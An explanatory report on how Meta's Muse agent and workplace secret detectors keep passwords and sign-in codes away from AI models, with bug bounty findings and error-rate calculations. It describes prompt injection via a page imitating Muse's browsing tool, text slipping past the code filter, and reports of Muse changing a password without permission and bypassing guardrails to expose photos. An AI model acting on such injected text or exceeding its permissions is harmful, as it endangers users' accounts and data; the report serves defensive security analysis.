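Comet's assistant could read the sign-in code because the website's email reached it unchanged. Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in the US on 8 September 2026, has a filter that is meant to remove such codes before the agent reads a message. Muse also keeps passwords and payment details in storage that the agent can't read. The two protections need different methods because Muse's software already has the stored passwords but doesn't have the code in a new email until the email arrives.

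Each user's Muse runs in the cloud on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with its own browser. Muse can book travel, send email and buy things, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent* cites an estimate from the research firm Sensor Tower that 1.8 million people were using it every day that autumn.

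### How Muse uses a password it can't see

Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), says that Muse has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Any credential the user shares goes into secure storage, and Muse can use it without seeing it. The statement doesn't explain how this works, and refers readers to a separate document on Muse's safety.

Press accounts outline how Muse protects passwords. According to AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*, a background program holds the real passwords and access tokens where the model can't read them. The model works with stand-in values called surrogates, and the program inserts the real ones only at the network boundary, where a request leaves the machine. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, also mentions surrogate tokens and encrypted vaults. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, confirms part of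 this in SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026), saying that the harness, the software that runs the model, "doesn't see real credentials".

If web sign-ins work this way, Ana's airline login would go roughly as follows:

1. Ana gives Muse her password, Tern/48Quay. The background program stores it and gives the model a surrogate, such as `airline-7f3`.
2. Muse enters the surrogate in the password field and submits the form.
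3. Before the request leaves the machine, the program replaces the surrogate with Tern/48Quay.
4. The airline receives the real password and signs Ana in.

A surrogate resembles a Browser Use placeholder, but it is swapped for the real password later. Browser Use and 1Password both put the real password into the page. If the swap happens at the network boundary, the page contains only the surrogate, so the model could take a screenshot of the field or read the page's source code without learning the password.

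The later swap creates some technical problems. Websites encrypt their traffic, so the program has to either handle each request before the browser encrypts it or decrypt it afterwards. Either way, it can read everything else in the request. Some sites also scramble a password inside the browser before sending it, and the program wouldn't detect a scrambled surrogate. If the airline displayed the password on its next page, the program would have to replace it with the surrogate before Muse saw the page. AI Central's outline is too brief to show how Muse handles any of these cases.

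Where the program can send the real value also matters. Deno's *Security* describes the same technique in a service that runs AI-generated code. If the generated code tries to print an API key, it gets only a placeholder. Deno inserts the real key when the code sends a request to an approved host. Muse would need a similar rule to avoid sending Tern/48Quay to a site that imitates the airline's.

Meta's launch statement doesn't mention such a rule for passwords, but Muse has a more general control that could include one. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine and has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet. SiliconANGLE explains that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and asks the user if it finds none. A policy that ties each password to its website would stop the lookalike more reliably than asking the user.

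The promise also covers passwords that users type into Muse's browser themselves. OpenAI makes no such promise for passwords typed while a user controls ChatGPT's cloud browser. Protecting typed passwords is harder because the software has to either intercept the keystrokes before they reach the page or keep the model from seeing the page until the password is gone.

An agent can also do damage with a password it can use but not see. The Indian Express article cites two unnamed people who said that Muse had changed a user's password without permission in a test before the launch. Some sites ask for the current password before such a change, but this check doesn't stop the agent if Muse's software supplies the stored password. Meta says that Muse consults the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A password change should also count as sensitive, because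 it can lock the user out.

### Who controls the machine

The virtual machine that runs Muse also holds the stored credentials, so only software on a single computer separates the two. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that researchers who took over a user's machine could reach the credentials stored there. Meta patched the weakness before the researchers published their findings in November 2026.

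Hiding a secret from the model doesn't hide it from someone who controls the computer. The background program needs Tern/48Quay in usable form to send it to the airline, and anyone with full control of the computer can read whatever its programs can read. Encrypting the storage helps only while the key is kept elsewhere, and the program needs the key every time Muse signs in. A surrogate therefore protects Ana if the model repeats too much of what it has read or follows instructions on a malicious web page, but not if an intruder gets past the model and takes control of the computer. 1Password accepts the same limit for Claude on a user's Mac.

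Storing passwords on another computer would reduce the damage from such an attack. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a proxy, a go-between program that runs outside the agent's environment and adds an API key to the agent's requests. An intruder who took over the environment could presumably still use the account through the proxy while the attack lasted, but couldn't copy the key. If Muse stored Ana's passwords this way, she would have to check what the intruder had done in her accounts but wouldn't have to change every password.

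Muse's card payments come closer to that arrangement. When the user pays through Link, Stripe's payment service, Link generates a card number that works for one purchase. The real number can stay with Link, and an intruder on the machine would find only numbers that Muse had already used or was about to use.

Meta could technically look inside a user's virtual machine, though its policies forbid it, Meta vice president David Singleton acknowledged to *Wired*, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta plans to offer a Confidential VM later in 2026, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. AI Central writes that Meta has promised to publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but has given no dates.

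The Confidential VM would replace a company policy with a technical barrier, an improvement for anyone who doesn't want to rely on Meta's restraint. It wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker who gets in through the agent's software, because that software has to work with the decrypted data. In September, an outside researcher found a possible way into a user's machine, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* adds that the user would first have had to click "allow" on a security notice.

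### Recognising a code that nobody has stored

Muse can replace Ana's password with a surrogate because Ana handed the password over first. Nobody can hand over a one-time code in advance, because it doesn't exist until the airline generates it. The code then arrives in an email that the airline wrote for a human reader, so a filter has to work out from the text alone which characters are the code.

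Suppose the airline writes: "Hello Ana, use 482913 to sign in. It expires in ten minutes. If you need help, quote customer number 748213." A filter that masked every six-digit number would also hide the customer number, which Ana may want Muse to find. A filter that masked only numbers near the word "code" would miss the sign-in code in this email, and would mask a discount code in the airline's next newsletter. The filter could also use other clues, such as the sender, a mention of an expiry time and whether Ana's agent is signing in at that moment, but none is reliable on its own.

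Another option is to have a second language model check each message. It would handle unfamiliar wording and other languages better, but it would have to read the code, and an attacker could write text to mislead it. Developers could limit the damage by giving this model no tools, so that it can only mark parts of a message for removal.

eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* describes Muse's version as email redaction filters that protect one-time passcodes, without explaining which clues they use. Whatever the method, the two kinds of mistake have different costs. If the filter wrongly masks the entry code for a holiday flat, Ana is annoyed and opens the email herself. If it misses a sign-in code, an attacker who has misled the agent may get into her account. It would therefore make sense for Meta to accept quite a few false alarms, although a filter that hid too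 many order numbers would make Muse worse at sorting mail.

When the filter works, it can also keep Muse from finishing a sign-in. Muse enters Ana's stored password, the airline emails a code, and Muse finds a blank where the code should be. Ana would then have to open her mail and type the code herself, which she can't do if Muse is working while she sleeps. In principle, the filter could store the code with her passwords and give Muse a surrogate that works only on the airline's site. This would prevent a theft like the one through Comet and still let Muse finish the sign-in. eWEEK doesn't report whether Muse does this.

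It is also unclear whether the filter removes password reset links, since eWEEK mentions only passcodes. Reset links are hard to identify because newsletters, invoices and booking confirmations are full of long, random-looking addresses, and a reset link may look much like the link to a boarding pass. If the filter left reset links in place, it would protect Ana's airline account only partly.

Since Muse stores Ana's password, Tern/48Quay, Meta could in theory have the software search incoming text for that exact value and mask it, as Browser Use does. Neither the launch statement nor eWEEK's report mentions such a search. Unless Meta has added one, Muse would read the password in the old email to Ana's brother, even though it keeps the password hidden when it signs in to the airline.

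### The findings Meta paid for

Most public information about the code filter comes from the disclosure of a flaw in it. On 2 November 2026, Meta disclosed several findings about Muse from its bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers who report security faults. eWEEK reports that one researcher received $90,000 for showing that specially formatted text could get past the filter. Meta says it has fixed this and the other weaknesses it disclosed.

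| Award | Weakness | What it put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | A security check trusted requests from outside the machine | Conversations and access tokens on test machines, before the launch |
| $90,000 | A web page imitated the messages of Muse's browsing tool | Muse took actions that its safeguards should have blocked |
| $90,000 | Specially formatted text got past the email filter | One-time codes |
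| $50,000 | A malicious Android app could open an attacker's page inside Muse's app | Possibly the credentials available to that part of the app |
| $1,000 | Someone with access to a Mac could misuse Muse's automatic updates | Whatever Muse's Mac app is allowed to do |

The award for the flaw in the code filter is as large as the one for a successful prompt injection, so Meta probably considers the filter an important barrier. The two flaws would have been more serious together, because an attack like the one on Comet needs both an agent that obeys a stranger and a code it can read. Even then, Sentinel would have had to let the code leave the machine. Nothing in eWEEK's report suggests that anyone combined the two flaws.

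The finding shows that the filter could fail on text designed to defeat it, but it doesn't measure how many codes the filter misses in ordinary mail. Ordinary emails may cause similar failures, because thousands of companies design their own sign-in emails and one could unintentionally choose a layout that the filter handles badly. A tester could check by requesting codes from a few hundred websites in several languages, mixing those emails with receipts and booking confirmations, and counting both the codes that reached the model and the harmless numbers that the filter removed.

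The evidence so far that the fixes work comes from Meta, which says its classifiers (programs trained to recognise attacks) now detect the browsing-tool trick and 100 variations of it. eWEEK points out that Meta's disclosure includes no independent validation and no false-positive rate. The result means little without a false-positive rate, because a classifier that flagged every web page would also catch all 100 variations.

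The $300,000 flaw was in a check that treated a certain label on a request as proof that the request came from inside the machine. When Meta moved the system to a new arrangement, requests from outside could carry the same label, and a researcher used this to read conversations and tokens on machines that Meta's own staff were testing. Meta shut the service down about four months before Muse went on sale. It hasn't disclosed how many machines were exposed, what the tokens gave access to, or whether it revoked them. As in the machine takeover, the researcher got the tokens without persuading the agent of anything.

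Meta has paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings about Muse, out of more than 630 submissions. The five awards in the table account for $531,000 of that amount, and eWEEK doesn't describe the other 59 findings. For comparison, Meta (2025) gives figures for the company's whole bounty programme.

| | Muse, to November 2026 | All Meta products, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | More than 630 | About 13,000 |
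| Valid findings | 64 | Almost 800 |
| Total paid | About $1.2 million | Over $4 million |
| Average per valid finding | About $19,000 | About $5,000 |

Without the largest award, the Muse average is still around $14,000. Either Muse has more serious flaws than Meta's other products, or Meta pays extra to attract researchers to it. Both are plausible for an agent that holds people's passwords. The count of 64 is weak evidence that Muse is less safe than its rivals, because it also depends on how many people were looking and how much Meta paid them. Meta still offers up to $300,000 for a single report.

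### What users have let Muse read

Before any filter runs, the user's permissions determine which accounts Muse can open. In Financial Express' *'User should always be in control'* (2026), Meta's Vishal Shah says users can let Muse only read their email, let it read and write email, or have it ask before every action. Read-only access makes it harder for a secret to leave by email, but the model can still read the whole mailbox.

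Users don't always know what they have permitted. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, installed Muse's Mac app and found that the agent could read all his text messages, although he believed he had explicitly denied it access. The app had copied the messages from his computer. Singleton replied that message syncing is opt-in, which implied that Aten must have switched it on. Aten is certain that he didn't, and argues that even if he did so by accident, Meta shouldn't design a product that surprises people like this.

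The public exchange doesn't settle who was right, but Muse could read the messages in either case. eWEEK describes the code filter as an email filter. If it doesn't cover synced texts, a single switch in the Mac app controls whether Muse can read the sign-in codes in them, and Aten, a technology columnist, may have been wrong about whether that switch was on. Anyone who installs the app could check whether Muse can read their texts by asking it to describe a recent one that contains nothing sensitive.

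A similar misunderstanding led Muse to disclose a user's home address. Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked Muse to sell some items on Facebook Marketplace and later complained that it had given his address to a stranger without permission. He then discovered that he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time" for a message template containing his address, so Muse sent the address to everyone who made an offer. By his own later account, he had granted permission, although The Indian Express still says Muse acted without it. With the same setting, Muse could send out a door code or Wi-Fi password if the template included one.

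Permissions also have to work the way the settings say they do. According to AI Central, Reuters reported that some Meta employees who tested Muse around the launch saw it bypass its guardrails and expose personal iCloud photos. A photo library can easily contain a snapshot of a router's label or a page of recovery codes, and a filter that searches email text wouldn't find either.

People can use Muse without giving it much to read. Engadget's writer connected only two accounts from outside Meta, OpenTable and Spotify, because an agent with access to a mailbox can see any identity card, tax form or medical record the owner has ever emailed. Muse still set up price trackers and turned saved Instagram videos into a recipe book. But it couldn't have moved Ana to an aisle seat without her airline account, and it would have needed her mail, or her help, to get past the emailed code.

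Muse relies on the model not to reveal secrets it can still read. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) says the company trained its newer models, which will soon run more of Muse, not to share private information without permission. This training might stop Muse from disclosing Tern/48Quay, but not from reading it. The announcement doesn't give a failure rate for the training, though Meta promises a fuller safety report. In the experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues, older models were also careful with passwords, but became less careful when an attacker asked for a password along with other details.

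The user can also disclose what the model has read. Meta paused Muse's sharing feature after sensitive conversations became publicly discoverable, eWEEK reports. If Muse had quoted an old email in one of those conversations, it would have exposed the password in that email. Muse also remembers details between conversations. Unlike users of OpenAI's dots, Ana can tell Muse to forget a specific thing, and Meta says she can look through a complete record of what Muse has done. If that record lists the emails Muse opened, she could find the one to her brother and change the password.

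## How passwords in workplace chats and documents are found and masked

Muse's filter looks for sign-in codes in email. An employer that lets an agent search its chats, support tickets and shared documents has a broader problem, because staff may have typed passwords, API keys and door codes there for years, in any wording. Software can search for these secrets and mask them before the agent reads the text. The best published detection rates are high, but they come mostly from tests on program code or invented messages. Even a low miss rate can leave many secrets unmasked in a large archive.

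### How common secrets are in chats and tickets

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) has the newest figures. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it has a reason to present the problem as large. Of the incidents it recorded inside companies in 2025, 28% involved secrets that appeared only outside program code, in tools such as Slack (chat), Jira (task tracking) and Confluence (shared documents). Another 68% involved only code, and 4% involved both. GitGuardian believes many companies now use a vault to keep secrets out of their code, while staff still paste the same secrets into chats.

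The 28% is a share of the secrets GitGuardian found, so it doesn't show how likely a given channel is to contain one. It would also rise if more customers let GitGuardian scan their chats. The report's method section mainly covers public code on GitHub and doesn't give the number of chat workspaces behind the figure. GitGuardian's report from the previous year found secrets in 2.4% of the Slack channels and 6.1% of the Jira tickets it analysed. At the Slack rate, a company with 500 channels would have about 12 that expose a secret to any agent allowed to search them all.

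Secrets in chats may also be more dangerous than those in code. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those in code. Incidents outside code were therefore about 30% more likely to be critical, not "13% more likely" as GitGuardian's summary says, because the gap is 13 percentage points. GitGuardian says this is because people paste credentials into chats while fixing something urgent, whereas colleagues and automatic checks review most code. However, GitGuardian's own software assigns the ratings and takes a secret's location into account, so the scoring may have produced part of the gap.

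### Three ways to recognise a secret

The simplest detectors look for known formats. Google's cloud API keys, for example, begin with "AIza", so a program can find every string with that beginning and the right length. This method is fast and rarely wrong. GitGuardian found 55.4% of the secrets in its 2026 count with detectors for specific services, mostly in public code. But someone has to write a rule for each service, and a password that a person made up has no fixed format.

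A second kind of detector looks for strings that seem random, as most machine-made keys do. It calculates each string's entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the string that each different character makes up. A random 40-character key typically scores about 4.8, and "banana" scores about 1.5. Ana's airline password, Tern/48Quay, and the word "documentary" both score 3.46, because each has eleven different characters. A threshold low enough to catch her password would also mask many ordinary words, order numbers and tracking codes.

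Both methods ignore what the surrounding text means. *Argus* (2025), a paper on a newer detector, says that common scanners produce many false alarms because they can't take context into account. They also miss secrets that look ordinary. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 sensitive secrets in settings files that Anthropic's coding agent had saved. Many were passwords typed as part of a command, and Apiiro says that two popular scanners missed most of these.

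The third method uses a language model to judge meaning, often after a pattern search has picked out candidates. Rahman and Wahab (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, tested this combination on code from 818 GitHub repositories. Their best model scored 0.985 on F1, which combines recall, the share of real secrets that a detector finds, and precision, the share of its findings that are real secrets. Rahman, Ahmed and Wahab (2026), in *IssueGuard*, applied a similar method to bug reports that developers post, and scored 92.7%. The lower score is consistent with secrets being harder to recognise in ordinary writing than in code, but the two tests used different models and data.

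Suppose someone at a small family firm writes in the company chat, "The door code is Grandma's birthday." A format detector finds no known prefix, and an entropy detector finds no random string. A combined detector also fails if its pattern search doesn't pass the sentence to the model. A language model that reads the whole message could recognise that it reveals a code, but it would have to mask the words "Grandma's birthday", which are harmless in almost any other sentence. If the model misses them, an agent with access to the firm's calendar can work out the digits.

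### Microsoft's Secret Finder

Microsoft's Secret Finder uses language models throughout. It became generally available in March 2026 as part of Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security staff. In *Introducing Secret Finder*, Chen (2026) explains that an analyst pastes in text from an email, chat or document. Separate stages then look for possible credentials, check whether they seem real, and identify what each one opens, such as a storage account. The analyst gets a list of findings, each with a confidence score.

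Knowing what each key opens helps an analyst decide which keys to disable first. Secret Finder reports secrets but doesn't mask them, so an employer that wanted to protect an agent's context would have to build software that sends every message through the detector and removes any secrets it finds.

In Microsoft's simpler test, which contained only keys for its own cloud storage, Secret Finder found every key and raised no false alarms. Pattern-based tools found about 40% of the keys. In a harder test with several kinds of credential and noisy emails, Secret Finder found 98.33% of the credentials, again with no false alarms.

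All the test messages were synthetic, so it is hard to say how well the results would hold for real ones. Generated messages about leaked keys may well describe each key more clearly than a hurried colleague would. Chen also doesn't give the size of the tests. Finding 59 of 60 secrets would give the 98.33% recall reported for the harder test. If that test did contain only 60 secrets, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 91%.

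A reader of Chen's article, Dean Gross, tried the message "FYI, this Guro274272 goes with email I sent", and Secret Finder reported no secrets. Chen replied that this was expected, because nothing in the text showed what the string was or what it opened, and flagging such strings would cause false alarms. That is reasonable for a tool whose users already have too many alerts, but it is less suitable for protecting an agent, because people who email a locked file often send the password separately in a message like this one. Secret Finder might recognise the password if the analyst pasted in both emails.

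### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, finds and masks private information in text. Anyone can download it, and it is small enough to run on a laptop. According to the model card by OpenAI (2026), it first reads the text once and estimates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to belong to each of eight categories of private information. One category, "secret", covers passwords, API keys and other credentials. The filter then chooses the most likely consistent set of labels for the whole text, so that it masks a long key as a unit instead of leaving gaps. Users can adjust this step to mask more or less.

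OpenAI announced an F1 score of 96% for the filter, measured on synthetic texts. The score covers all kinds of personal data, including names, addresses and phone numbers, so it doesn't show how well the filter finds passwords. The model card reports two tests of password detection. One uses CredData, a collection of real program code containing credentials. The other uses short invented sentences, only some of which include a clue such as "my password is". In *ASIRF*, Priyadarshini and Ghanem (2026) also tested the filter on CredData to compare it with their own detector.

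| Test of the "secret" category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Program code, OpenAI's test | 74.7% | 96.5% |
| Program code, Priyadarshini and Ghanem's test | 81.1% | 86.1% |
| Short sentences, clue before the secret | 98.7% | 70.8% |
| Short sentences, clue after the secret | 100% | 41.6% |
| Short sentences, no clue | 100% | 36.1% |

The filter finds nearly all the secrets in code but misses many in short sentences. Word order matters a great deal in those sentences. Judging by these results, the filter would be much more likely to mask Ana's password in "The password is Tern/48Quay" than in "Tern/48Quay is the password". The individual percentages are fairly rough, since each set has about 1,200 sentences across all eight categories, so perhaps 150 for secrets.

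The last row of the table matters most for chats. When someone asks for the Wi-Fi password, a colleague may reply with only the password. A filter that processes each message separately then has no context to identify the reply as a password. An employer would probably get better results by giving the filter the whole conversation, including the question.

Even then, the clue may be too far away. OpenAI tested the filter on texts in which the writer says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. The filter missed the number more often as the distance between the two grew. OpenAI suggests that the training data contained too few such cases. The filter's design must also contribute. In each of its eight layers, a token can take in information from at most 128 tokens on either side, so a clue can affect only text within about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750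 words. The filter accepts texts more than a hundred times that long, but a note on the first page of a manual can hardly help it recognise a password on the tenth.

Privacy Filter might still protect the family firm's door code by accident, because it also masks dates of birth. If it hid Grandma's date of birth in the firm's files, an agent that read the chat message couldn't work out the code, but it also couldn't remind anyone of her birthday.

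OpenAI says the filter may also miss credentials in new formats and keys broken up by spaces or punctuation, and may mask harmless random strings or sample passwords. In texts with unusual spacing, it found 63.1% of the private information across all categories. OpenAI says the filter is one layer of protection and doesn't guarantee safety, and recommends that organisations test it on their own kind of text first.

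Other researchers' results support that advice, though they concern personal data more than passwords. Priyadarshini and Ghanem found that Privacy Filter's recall fell to 53.0% on synthetic texts about cybersecurity, while their own detector reached 94.3% with its best model. However, they had given their detector definitions written for these datasets, and the texts may have included sensitive details that Privacy Filter has no category for. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the filter on 32 collections of text. In most of those about personal data, between 46% and 69% of what it flagged didn't match the labels. Some of those flags were probably justified, since two of the collections label only details about the text's author.

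### Where the detector runs

A language model that checks messages for secrets has to read them, so a secret enters the detector's context even if it never reaches the agent's. Privacy Filter can only label text, so hidden instructions in an email might make it mislabel a password but couldn't make it forward one.

Where the detector runs determines who else receives the text. Privacy Filter can run on the employer's own computers, so unmasked text can stay there, as OpenAI points out. Rahman and Wahab chose small models partly for the same reason. Security Copilot is a cloud service, so whatever an analyst pastes into it goes to Microsoft. That adds little risk for a company whose email Microsoft already stores, but more for one that keeps its chats elsewhere.

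The detector's output also needs protection. In its most detailed format, Privacy Filter lists every item it found, unmasked, beside the masked text. If a developer saved this output to a log, it would contain a list of the company's secrets. Secret Finder's reports would be even more useful to a thief, because they also list what each credential opens.

OpenAI uses an adapted version of Privacy Filter in what it calls its own privacy-preserving workflows, but doesn't say that these include ChatGPT reading a user's emails or documents.

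A detector can also run before a secret reaches the archive. IssueGuard is a browser extension that checks a report while the developer is typing and warns about anything that looks like a credential. The developer knows whether the string is a real credential, so a false alarm takes only a moment to dismiss. This approach doesn't protect secrets already in the archive, and people in a hurry may ignore the warning.

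### What the error rates add up to

Suppose Ana's employer has 40 secrets in the chats that its agent may search, and its detector has a 95% chance of catching each one. On average, the detector will miss two. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The table gives the same calculation for other detection rates, including two from the tests of Secret Finder and Privacy Filter.

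| Chance of catching each secret | Average number missed | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 70.8% (Privacy Filter, short sentences with the clue first) | 11.7 | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 2 | 87% |
| 98.33% (Secret Finder, harder test) | 0.7 | 49% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 4% |

Even at the rate Microsoft reports, the employer would have about an even chance of leaving at least one secret readable. The misses wouldn't be independent, because a detector that misses one password in a certain kind of message will probably miss others like it. The average number missed would stay the same, but the misses would come in groups, so a company might have none or a dozen. A missed secret does no harm until the agent opens the message containing it, but an agent that searches the archive every day will open many messages.

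If the detector also wrongly masks something in 1% of harmless messages, 10,000 such messages will produce about 100 wrong masks. With 38 of the 40 secrets caught, only about 28% of the masks would hide a real secret. Staff who kept seeing masked order numbers might ask for a less sensitive setting, which would let more secrets through. The employer could make false alarms less annoying by letting staff open the original message, which they are allowed to read anyway.

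Benchmarks are a poor guide to the number of false alarms, because they often contain far more sensitive data than everyday messages. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, addressed this by running detectors on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and adjusting each detector until its false alarms stayed below a fixed limit. They then compared how much sensitive data each detector still found. Their own detector covers bank details, phone numbers and other personal identifiers, but not passwords. An employer could run the same test on a sample of its own messages to find out how many secrets a detector catches at a false-alarm rate staff will tolerate.

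### Narrower reading permissions

An agent can't expose a secret in a channel it isn't allowed to open, even if a detector would have missed the secret. In IT-Online's *Sanctioned AI agents, not hackers, leaking credentials between departments* (2026), Heino Gevers of the security company Mimecast describes how a password spreads when permissions are too broad. An employee pastes it into a shared channel. Another department's AI assistant can also read the channel and indexes the message, so the password ends up in that department's records, although nobody there asked for it.

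The employer can prevent this by giving each agent access only to the channels and folders its job requires. This is easier than finding every secret, because the employer doesn't need to know where the secrets are. However, the agent can't answer questions about anything outside those places, and someone has to update its access as projects and teams change.

Staff may also get around a restriction that slows them down. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a case from the security company NordLayer in which an employee's AI assistant couldn't open the company's Confluence pages through its official connection. The employee asked whether an API token would work instead, and it did. An employer that limits these connections should also limit who can create API tokens.

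The other case shows that permissions are often too coarse. A coding assistant needed one access token from a file that also held production passwords and credentials for other systems. It read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. Permission to read a file normally covers every line in it, so the token should have been in its own file or, better, in a vault that releases one item at a time.

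### Changing every password that turns up

Changing a password makes all its copies useless, including those nobody has found, which is a large advantage over masking. In data from an attack on software developers, GitGuardian found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same computer. If a detector had a 95% chance of catching each copy, and its misses were independent, it would miss at least one of the eight about a third of the time.

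An employer could require that any password seen in a message be changed. A colleague, a slow overnight scan or the agent itself still has to find the password, but only once. The employer then has to give the new password to the people who need it some other way, such as through a shared vault, or it will soon end up in the same archive.

Companies often don't replace exposed secrets. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found in public code and confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. The figure may be different for secrets in chats, but a company that leaves a key active after publishing it is unlikely to act faster on one that only staff can see.

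How hard a password is to change depends on what uses it. Ana can change her airline password in a few minutes. A database password may be in several programs, in automated build systems and in an outside contractor's files, and any of these that still has the old password after the change will stop working. GitGuardian thinks many teams do nothing because they fear this. It recommends keeping these secrets in a central vault and automating their replacement, which takes work at the start but makes each later change much easier.

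### Short-lived tokens

A leaked token that expires automatically stops working even if nobody notices the leak. If a developer pastes a one-hour token into a chat, it will be useless to an agent that finds the message the next day. GitGuardian recommends replacing permanent keys with such tokens wherever possible. It points to SPIFFE, a standard under which each program proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential when it needs one.

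This protects an archive well but does less for new messages. An agent that starts work whenever a message arrives could read the token within seconds, while it is still valid. A shorter lifetime reduces that risk, but programs then have to request tokens more often, and a long job may need several.

The main drawback is the engineering work needed to set up the system that issues the tokens, keep it running, and change every program that expects a permanent key. If the system fails, the programs that rely on it can't get new tokens. Some outside services accept only permanent keys, so most companies would have to use both tokens and permanent keys for a while. The system is also an attractive target, because an intruder who controlled it could issue tokens to himself.

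### Passkeys

Passkeys offer stronger protection for accounts that people sign in to, because they leave no secret in the archive that a detector could miss or an agent could read.

This works fully only if the passkey replaces the password. Many sites keep the password as an alternative after a user adds a passkey, so a password in an old message still works. Ana would have to remove the password, or change it if the airline doesn't let her remove it. Account recovery by email could also still give access to the account.

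Passkeys take less engineering work than short-lived tokens but more of people's time. The website has to support them, staff have to set them up on their devices, and the employer needs a procedure for lost phones. A person normally has to approve each sign-in, so passkeys don't suit agents that run overnight or programs that connect to each other. Short-lived tokens are more useful in those cases.

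Neither can replace the family firm's door code if the door has an ordinary keypad. The firm could change the code to random digits and tell staff in person, but it would have to do so again whenever someone wrote the new code in the chat.
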